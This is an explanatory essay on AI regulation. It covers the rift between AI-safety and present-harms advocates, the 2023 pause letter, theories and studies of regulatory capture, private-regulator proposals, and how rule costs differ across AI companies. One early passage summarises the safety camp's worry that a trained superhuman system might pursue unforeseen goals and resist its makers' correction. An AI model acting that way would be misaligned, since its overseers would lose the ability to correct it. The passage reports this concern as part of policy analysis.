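# Industry money and the split between AI safety and present-harm advocates in AI regulation

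## The companies, the two groups of experts and the rules they dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws and official rules on how companies build AI systems and how people and organisations use them. Companies with money at stake in AI lobby over these rules, as companies do in other industries. The researchers and advocates who want stricter rules disagree about which dangers should come first. Some give priority to a catastrophe that more powerful future systems might cause, and others to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers. A comprehensive policy would address both, through a single law or a coordinated set of laws.

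### The safety camp and the present-harms camp

The safety camp consists of researchers and advocates who give priority to catastrophic or existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) from advanced AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research organisation in California, holds one of the starkest versions of this view. He thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The camp worries because engineers train modern AI on vast amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet tell from a trained model what it will pursue in a new situation. If such a system came to outthink people, its makers might be unable to correct it. The camp also includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two scientists whose work underlies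 today's models, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. A typical demand is that governments halt or closely supervise the training of the most capable systems until developers can show that they can control them.

The present-harms camp is made up of researchers and advocates who prioritise harms AI already causes; many of them call their field AI ethics. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google dismissed her in 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League. People in this camp typically worry that a hiring or policing system will learn old prejudices from its training data and apply them to thousands of people, who never find out why they lost the job or drew the attention of the police. They also ask who profits from AI. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy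 research organisation, argues that the push to put AI everywhere is "granting tech companies and the people that run them new kinds of power". The camp typically wants companies to disclose their training data, check a system for unfair effects before using it on people, and take responsibility for any damage it does.

Writers on the subject use other names for the two groups, some unfriendly. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, wrote of "doomers" and "ethicists". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) draws a more useful contrast, in which safety researchers treat the behaviour of AI as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice.

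### Companies with different stakes

"The industry" is shorthand for businesses whose interests often conflict. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so rules on training affect them first. Large platforms such as Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company earn most of their money from advertising, software or cloud computing, and they put AI into products that billions of people already use. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors, so they care about anything that limits how much computing power customers buy or where chips can be shipped. Venture capital investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many young companies, on which fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily than on large ones.

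Deployers are the largest group but get the least press. A deployer is a business or public body, such as a bank, hospital, employer or insurer, that uses a model in a product or decision that affects people. It has usually bought the model from a developer, the company that built it. Many deployers would not call themselves AI companies, yet a law on automated decisions may cost them more than it costs OpenAI.

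These differences were already visible in 2023, when Schneier pointed out in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* that the heads of OpenAI and Meta were asking for rules that would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups, while some investors in start-ups fought all regulation. This argument rests on who would benefit, which does not establish anyone's motive. Investors have since made the accusation themselves. According to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, those who want AI to advance as fast as possible accuse established developers, particularly Anthropic, of using talk of safety for regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

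The companies also have ties to their critics. According to Justen, Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of human extinction from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor in 2010. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, reportedly over safety, and took early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ranked among the safety movement's most influential donors. Justen, whose employer receives money from Moskovitz's philanthropy, put Moskovitz's stake at more than $500 million and noted that it reportedly moved to a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Some in the safety camp regard Anthropic as the cautious competitor the field needs, while others consider it hypocritical. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has launched his own political fund, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex"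 for the public's dislike of AI.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, or when somebody uses it to make a decision.

During training, a developer runs data through thousands of processors, often for months, to adjust the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the model's behaviour. A rule at this stage can require a company to notify the government, take security precautions or stop. To define which models the rule covers, lawmakers often set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. A threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, for instance, would exclude nearly every university and small business. A company can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, but that amount is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods produce more capable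 models with the same computation, and a small, badly made program that screens job applicants would fall far below the threshold.

Release is the stage at which people outside the company get access to the model. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access, so they can watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No one can recall those copies, so a requirement to test before release matters more for open-weight models. It also places a heavier burden on the small companies and academics who depend on free models. Rules on release typically require safety tests, outside audits or published results.

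Rules on use apply to the decisions AI is used to make. In *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, a late 2023 opinion article in The Hill, Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg gave the American example of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill, which Congress had not yet taken up, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments of automated decision systems. The same language model may be harmless when it drafts a letter and harmful when it ranks tenants, and a rule on use can treat the two cases differently. It does little about a danger that arises inside a developer's laboratory before there are any customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) raises another problem, which is that a regulator who pursues application builders one by one may miss the few large firms that set the technology's direction.

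The safety camp aligns only loosely with training rules, and the present-harms camp with use rules, because both camps also want developers to disclose more and to pay for the harm they cause.

In the United States, another question is whether Congress or the states should write the rule. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, forbid them to exceed it, or bar them from legislating on the subject at all. A company that sells in all fifty states has a legitimate reason to want one rule instead of fifty, but it also gains if that rule is weak or if Congress blocks state laws without replacing them. Justen reports that a 2025 proposal to penalise states that regulated AI failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1.

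### The pause letter of 2023 and the reply

The two camps had been at odds for years before an open letter brought their quarrel into the newspapers. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in the safety camp. No pause followed, and developers have long since surpassed the model the letter used as its reference point, but people still divide over AI much as they did over the letter.

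The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories would agree on shared safety procedures, which outside experts would audit. The signatories' reasons included extreme risks, such as losing control of civilisation or creating "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people, and more immediate ones, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs. They also proposed longer-term measures, which were new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing, and liability for harm. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

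The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models. On 31 March the four replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), accusing the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They added that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They asked for regulation that would force companies to disclose training data and model designs, and make builders accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, from gig workers to migrants at automated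 borders, to have a say.

The four-author reply went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media, because it had already agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks. It also endorsed the letter's statement that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. The dispute was over emphasis, whether the extreme scenarios were believable, and who was making the argument. Mitchell also raised a practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A compute threshold is one way to define that. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

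Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the March letter, which would have stopped the companies' work for half a year. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No leader of Meta signed. The statement did not commit the companies to any specific action. Sceptics will take this as proof that executives are happy to talk about extinction as long as they don't have to do anything about it, but an executive who sincerely feared extinction and thought a pause would only help less careful rivals would have done the same.

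The argument continued in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation to control the pace of frontier AI development. Franzen (2026) replied in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the greater worry was people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

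### People who fit neither camp, or both

The division into two camps is convenient but partly false. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls it a "false binary" and first criticizes the labels. It argues that "near-term" doesn't fit discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that loss of control can't safely be called "long-term" if it could do serious damage within a decade. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that someone arrested because of a faulty algorithm has no safety problem. Using "ethics" only for present harms is also misleading, because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position.

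Bristow and colleagues argue more broadly that people's opinions do not fall into two fixed sets. A researcher may think that AI will soon do most paid work, that a handful of companies hold undemocratic power, and that open-weight models are a good thing. Such a researcher fits neither stereotype. They also list groups that the two-camp picture leaves out, including open-source developers, security professionals and people outside rich countries. They argue from examples and do not count how many people hold mixed views.

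A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name an existential threat. Because the question asked only about their greatest worry, a researcher who answered "misinformation" might still think extinction possible. Some advocates openly raise both kinds of concern. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of misinformation and malicious use in the same press release that carried the extinction statement. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats.

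### Two claims about the dispute

Bell and Rotenberg wrote in The Hill that the two camps' priorities are "far from diametrically opposed", although many accounts of AI policy assume the camps are too far apart to support one comprehensive policy. Bell and Rotenberg also blamed the rift for inaction in Congress. Arnold and Toner likewise held that the feud was leaving technology lobbyists with little opposition, though they conceded that regulating AI over the industry's objections was always going to be hard. Camps that are hostile to each other may still want compatible laws, and comparing what they ask for would show whether they do.

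The other common claim is that industry money decides which AI risks get attention. It often appears as the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk benefits industry by reducing attention to present harms. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* maintains that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) makes a milder claim, that narratives about human-level AI obscure structural harms and market concentration. If this is right, companies have agenda-setting power, which is influence over which problems reach officials, as distinct from what officials decide about them.

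Some industry statements reject warnings of catastrophe instead of promoting them. Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who opposed regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". They also describe a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both existential risk and tech ethics under the heading "The Enemy". The claim may therefore be true of only some companies. Testing it requires finding out which company paid, what it paid for, and whether officials then looked at a different problem from the one they would otherwise have taken up.

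## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from ordinary influence

The idea of regulatory capture comes from economists who studied how industries influence their regulators, decades before anyone lobbied over AI. Writers on AI often apply the term too loosely, to any law a company likes or any friendly meeting between an executive and a minister. Nearly every law pleases some company, so this usage can't show whether industry money changed anything.

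### Stigler's theory of regulation

Most research on regulatory capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry normally acquires its regulation, and that the government then designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. The usual view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can compel people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler listed four ways for an industry to profit from this power: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices.

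Stigler expected a politically strong industry to prefer limits on competitors over cash subsidies, because subsidies would soon attract new firms seeking a share. He pointed to the airlines, whose federal regulator had not allowed a new trunk line to start since 1938. In road haulage, the number of licensed interstate carriers kept falling even though freight traffic grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year. Investors allege this form of capture when they accuse established AI developers of using safety rules to keep out start-ups.

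Stigler's most detailed evidence concerns limits on the weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in low limits. He found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average railway haul was long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where more of the roads had a good surface. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The pattern fits capture, although a legislature that cared only about its roads would also have set lower limits where the roads were poor. Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains, a difference that road wear cannot explain.

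Voters put up with such rules because they rarely vote on them directly. They elect representatives who decide many questions at once, and hardly anyone with an ordinary interest in the price of freight will study truck weights, though a railway will. But Stigler did not think that industries got everything they wanted. Small firms tend to have more say in a political decision than in the market, official procedures cause expensive delays, and powerful outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line, also influence the outcome.

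Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An anniversary essay at ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Richard Epstein, a law professor, argues in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) that industry loses far more often than Stigler supposed. The Clayton Act of 1914, for example, exempted unions and farm groups from antitrust law and gave the government power to block mergers. In Epstein's account, industries lose when an issue stirs up the public and win on small amendments that few people notice. A major issue, he says, leads to a big new law, which industry whittles down once attention moves elsewhere.

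The economist Sam Peltzman takes a position between the two, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. A big drug company can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective than a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

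### A test with three conditions

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Their definition covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out competitors. It is easier to apply when split into three conditions, all of which must hold:

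1. Companies sought the outcome.
2. Their influence changed what officials did.
3. The public is worse off than it would have been without that influence.

It is easiest to establish what companies sought, using lobbying records, letters and proposed amendments. Public statements are less reliable evidence. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

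To show that influence changed the outcome, one has to compare the law with the one officials would have passed if companies had not tried to influence it. Successive drafts help because they show when a clause was added and how it was worded. If it appears shortly after a company asks for it, in the company's own wording, coincidence is unlikely. A long list of meetings is much weaker evidence, because a company may hold fifty meetings and change nothing.

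People disagree most about whether the public is worse off. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts, Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. But "harm" covers both discrimination and human extinction, so a law with strict rules for frontier models and none for hiring software might look captured to the present-harms camp and sensible to the safety camp.

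The conditions separate capture from several things that resemble it. Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials. It may fail, and if it succeeds, it may produce a better law. Sharing expertise is harder to tell apart from capture because the same person often does both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime to a hearing, where they mixed useful information with points that suited the company. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

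Corruption means that an official trades a decision for a private reward. An official who takes a bribe is corrupt even if they would have made the same decision without it. Capture can happen while everyone obeys the law and believes what they say, for instance when officials learn about a technology only from the people who sell it. Governments can also fail without being captured by industry, as when legislators pass a bad AI law because they are rushed or confused.

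### Hard cases

A common difficulty is that the same rule can attract people who want it on principle and people who expect to make money from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such a coalition "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they objected to drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the same laws because they closed legal sellers for the day. Such a coalition makes a rule easier for politicians to deliver, because both groups work to get it passed and carried out.

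Suppose a frontier developer backs a law requiring outside safety tests for every powerful model. The safety camp also wants the law, but a smaller rival cannot afford the tests. Although the developer sought the law, there is no capture if legislators would have passed it anyway because the public demanded it, since the developer's influence made no difference. If its support tipped the vote, the public may still be better off, as long as the tests prevent more harm than the loss of a competitor causes. But if the developer also persuades officials to exempt models it uses only inside the company, where the same dangers exist, the exemption may be a product of capture even if the rest of the law is sound.

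The present-harms camp can end up in a similar coalition. Several experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of direct regulation of general-purpose models. Many people in the present-harms camp also want rules on use, for their own reasons. A company's support for one side of an argument is therefore weak evidence about whether that side is right.

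California's 2018 privacy law is a harder case. Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* that a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and the legislature hurried to pass its own law to forestall it. Legislators relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the requirements. Large firms could also absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Yet the law expanded users' rights, and other jurisdictions considered similar legislation.

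Industry sought a softer law and got one, so whether this was capture depends on what the law is compared with. Californians were probably better off than with no privacy law, but they may have been worse off than under the initiative. Dickinson does not claim that the initiative would have made good policy, and one of his sources warns that the legislature could not have amended it later. The initiative is the fairer comparison, though, because companies influenced the contents of the law rather than the decision to have one. Dickinson concludes that the realistic choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". His own example contradicts this, because the law created new rights against Google, which the company is unlikely to have wanted.

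An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the companies and investors who make it are sincere, because it often serves their interests. They also cite research on how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire business. A company that opposes a safety rule can say it is defending small competitors, but that claim needs the same evidence as any other.

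### What 17 experts reported

Much lobbying leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had seen it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, and promised anonymity. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and Britain. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

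| Mechanism | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers and think tanks that advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or publicising favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
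| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Revolving door, relationship networks, shared group identity, capture of private regulators, public relations | Jobs, personal ties, common loyalties, influence over auditors and standards bodies, and publicity | 3 to 6 each |
| Procedural obstruction, information overload | Delaying official work or flooding it with material | 1 each |

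Agenda-setting took several forms. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. They published voluntary safety policies that could become the default for legislation. An AI ethics researcher said that attention to generated text and images let AI's uses in policing, surveillance and the military go ignored. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. Officials need technical detail to write good rules, but civil society groups without engineers drop out of such discussions.

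The information companies withhold can matter as much as what they say. One interviewee noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Two interviewees independently cited Cédric O as an example of the revolving door. He is a former French official who joined the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in European law that would exempt the company. Other interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem in AI.

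Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed Stigler's kind of capture, in which companies use regulation to affect competition. One of them said that developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because their products hadn't succeeded commercially, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that expense already keeps most competitors out.

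The interviewees also disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. A policy analyst believed that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. The former staffer suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that complying would cost them little while their competitors had to catch up. Both may be right about different companies, or about different people in the same company.

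Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. That judgement is almost three years old and predates much of the legislation now in dispute. The sample was small and not random. The table counts how many people considered a mechanism important, not how often it succeeds, and people notice events such as dinners more easily than assumptions they all share.

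### What 100 news articles contain

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in the news. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss press reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research to list 27 mechanisms in five categories. Ten mechanisms concern public argument and research, such as hyping a technology or sponsoring events. Six are ways around the law, from ignoring it to bribery. Four influence policy directly through lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and economic threats against governments. Four work through the market, for example when an industry consortium writes technical standards without other interested parties. The remaining three are conflicts of interest, including the revolving door and officials who own part of a company they oversee.

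The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had assembled, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most common categories were influence on public argument and evasion of the law, which included disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

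In 49 articles, the team also found a narrative that justified the companies' actions. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an AI race, came third. Competitiveness followed at 12%, and complaints about unclear or inconsistent rules at 7%. Governments often repeated these arguments, especially the one about competitiveness. None of the 11 narratives on the list is a warning about human extinction. This counts against the distraction claim, especially as the sample covers the British summit on AI safety.

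The labels depended heavily on judgement. Two team members read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They shared at least one label on another 44 and none on 35. One report described a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as an attempt to build closer ties with the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of the government and the other did not, and the team eventually dropped the label. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and the team left out instances on which the pair could not agree. Discussion corrects oversights but does not show that other researchers would reach the same result.

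The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection and 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The experts had gathered articles about capture, while Reuters covers news in general, and private lobbying seldom makes the news.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, so the 249 instances cannot be counted as captured rules. Several of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a product can do or complaining about unfair treatment, meet none of the three conditions unless an official then changes a rule. The paper is a useful catalogue of tactics to look for, but its conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what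 the articles support.

### Capture as an argument against a regulator

One response to the risk of regulatory capture is to avoid creating a powerful regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes this case against a single government regulator for AI. Ball accepts that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves, usually without corruption, because officials tend to defer to people who know more than they do. But he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he worries more about others who stand to lose from AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. In his view, a central regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where any of these groups could press for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI's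 work.

Ball would have the government license several private regulators instead. A developer could choose to join one, follow its safety and security standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition between the private regulators is supposed to keep costs down and encourage better methods. The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. To counter this, Ball would let a government commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer under it would then lose its protection from lawsuits.

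The theory of capture also applies to private regulators. Wei and colleagues had already warned that companies can influence auditors, who attend the same events and may lack independence, and noted that this was common in finance before the 2008 crash. Companies also have more money and staff than anyone else for taking part in the committees that write technical standards. Under Ball's proposal, developers would choose their regulators, which gives each regulator a reason to please them. Ball calls the threat to revoke a licence a "blunt instrument". It could deter the commission as much as the developers, because punishing one lax regulator might expose half the industry to lawsuits. Ball concedes that such political pressures threaten any regulation of almost any technology, and proposes competition as an imperfect remedy.

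Capture can also lead to a decision to have no regulator, as the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews feared. All three conditions hold if companies lobby against a new agency, legislators drop the plan because of that lobbying, and people come to harm that the agency would have prevented. The other interest groups do not always distort policy. A doctors' association that demands human review of an AI diagnosis may be protecting its members' fees, their patients or both. Ball accepts that such groups have a right to argue their case, but wants legislatures to settle these conflicts in the open.

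Opponents of a central regulator disagree about the alternative. Dickinson would leave most new technology to the courts, which can apply long-standing general law as cases arise. Ball thinks lawsuits over misuse are a poor fit for frontier AI, because judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first standards. Fear of capture gives both a reason to distrust a powerful agency but doesn't determine what should replace it.

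### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The proposed safeguards mostly try to make officials less dependent on industry. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials can check what companies tell them, and independent funding for researchers and auditors. They also favour stricter ethics rules on jobs after government service, disclosure of contacts with lobbyists, and better access for groups outside industry. A European think-tank executive told them that access matters most before a proposal is drafted, because the first draft fixes so much of what follows. Ball, who sees the same problem in private regulators, suggests that their staff sell any shares in AI companies, that people who have recently left the industry stay off their boards, and that the law cap the proportion of their staff with an industry background.

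Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough, and one expected the disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to be only slightly effective. Another had attended dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible. Many saw no practical remedy for the deference that comes from admiring successful executives. Some safeguards also have drawbacks. Wider consultation slows rulemaking for a technology that changes quickly, and a strict ban on hiring from industry would deprive the government of people who understand the models.

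Tobacco control offers a stricter approach. Birhane and colleagues draw on the work of Kelley Lee, who calls for a separation between public and private interests, binding rules on contact between government and industry, enforced transparency, and protection of academic research from industry influence. Tobacco companies manipulated information, offered financial incentives and used preemption, and all of these tactics have counterparts in AI policy. Lee's remedy is harder to transfer, because a health ministry can write a smoking ban without the industry's help, while an AI regulator may need access to a model that only its developer has. It would therefore be better to record and limit contact between AI companies and regulators than to forbid it.

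There is little direct evidence that any of these measures prevents capture. Birhane and colleagues admit that campaigns to hold tobacco, drug and oil companies to account have often fallen short. They put some hope in public pressure, and cite a review of climate activism that found strong evidence that it affects public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it affects voting and how politicians communicate. The review did not test whether activism makes regulators more independent. Birhane and colleagues also mention a 2021 campaign that pressed the US government to change its position on waiving trade rules for Covid-related medical technology. That one success shows that organised citizens can sometimes beat a rich industry, as Epstein's chapter for ProMarket would predict for an issue in the headlines.

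Some amendments attract little public attention, because few people campaign over a definition in an annex. A requirement to publish dated drafts and the amendments that companies and advocacy groups propose would at least let outsiders see whose wording ended up in the law. Disclosure might not stop a company from getting its way, but it would provide evidence of whether the company's influence changed the outcome, which lobbying totals and lists of meetings cannot provide.

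## What different AI companies gain or lose from regulation

Knowing what a rule would cost a company and its competitors makes it easier to interpret the company's support for the rule. These costs vary so much among AI companies that a requirement that would ruin one business may protect another.

### Who pays for which rule

The table below is based on how each kind of company makes money. Many firms fit more than one row. Microsoft, for example, develops AI, deploys it and invests in it.

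| Kind of company | Rules likely to cost it most | Rules likely to help it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Delays to a release, liability for what users do, payment for copyrighted training data | Licences or tests that smaller rivals cannot afford, export controls that slow foreign rivals |
| Open-weight developer | Export limits on model weights, liability for copies it cannot recall | Compute thresholds that exempt smaller models, government purchases of open models |
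| Chipmaker | Export controls on chips, limits on training | Mandatory security features in hardware, public spending on computing |
| Venture investor | Fixed compliance costs, liability for developers | Exemptions for small firms, one federal rule in place of many state rules |
| Deployer | Anti-discrimination duties, audits, human review of decisions | Duties on developers to test and document their models |

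Much of the evidence on what companies want comes from early 2025, when the White House asked the public for advice on its planned AI Action Plan. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines the replies, which conflict on nearly every rule in the table.

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. An established developer can afford to apply, and the licensing requirement protects it from newcomers. But officials can reject its next model as well as a newcomer's.

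Compute thresholds are designed to exempt small firms, but Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, complained of "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses" and asked the government to punish people who misuse AI. The complaint makes some commercial sense because a start-up below the threshold often buys its models from a company above it, which can pass on its compliance costs. A start-up that is exempt today may also cross the threshold once computing gets cheaper.

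Developers and deployers have opposing interests on liability, because one may have to pay for harm that the other does not. IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, asked for "clear differentiations between obligations for developers and deployers", with controls on the riskiest uses. Many of those controls would fall on IBM's customers. True Ventures, an investment firm, opposed making developers pay for harm that occurs after they sell a model.

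If the law made developers pay for the books, articles and images they train on, every developer would lose money, but a rich one could afford contracts with the main publishers and a university laboratory could not. Open-weight developers face an additional risk because thousands of people would already have copies of a released model if a court ruled against it.

AI companies disagree most openly about export controls. Anthropic urged the White House to tighten controls on computing hardware, restrict the export of certain model weights and make agreements with countries where chip smuggling is likely. Anthropic doesn't sell chips or publish the weights of its main models, so others would bear most of the cost. Meta, which was then promoting open-weight models, said that controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company,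 wanted open models to move freely around the world. Intel recommended building security features into processors, which would help its sales whether or not the features improved security.

Anti-discrimination duties fall mainly on deployers, and these too are harder for small companies to meet. An employer might have to check whether a hiring program rejects women or disabled applicants more often, and explain the results to a regulator. JPMorgan Chase told the White House that it already had a "thorough, well-established risk and control framework", which a young lending company would have to build. Algorithmic impact assessments are studies of how a system might harm people, and True Ventures called them a "gut punch to startups".

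Even a voluntary standard can suit one business better than another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the French open-weight developer Mistral last. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source work, since businesses that use its models can add whatever safety controls they need. Businesses can do this, but malicious users can also remove the controls.

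Companies also lobby on different subjects. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta's lobbyists concentrated on issues including child safety online, privacy and energy. OpenAI's disclosures covered copyright and cloud computing, and Anthropic's covered export controls and AI safety standards. Each list roughly matches the company's largest legal risks or opportunities.

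### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

How a rule's cost grows can matter as much as what the rule covers. One hypothetical firm has annual revenue of $10 billion and 500 million users, most of whom pay nothing. Another has annual revenue of $20 million and sells specialist software to 100,000 users.

| Hypothetical yearly cost | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost of $10 million | 0.1% of revenue | 50% of revenue |
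| Liability averaging $1 per user | $500 million, or 5% of revenue | $100,000, or 0.5% of revenue |

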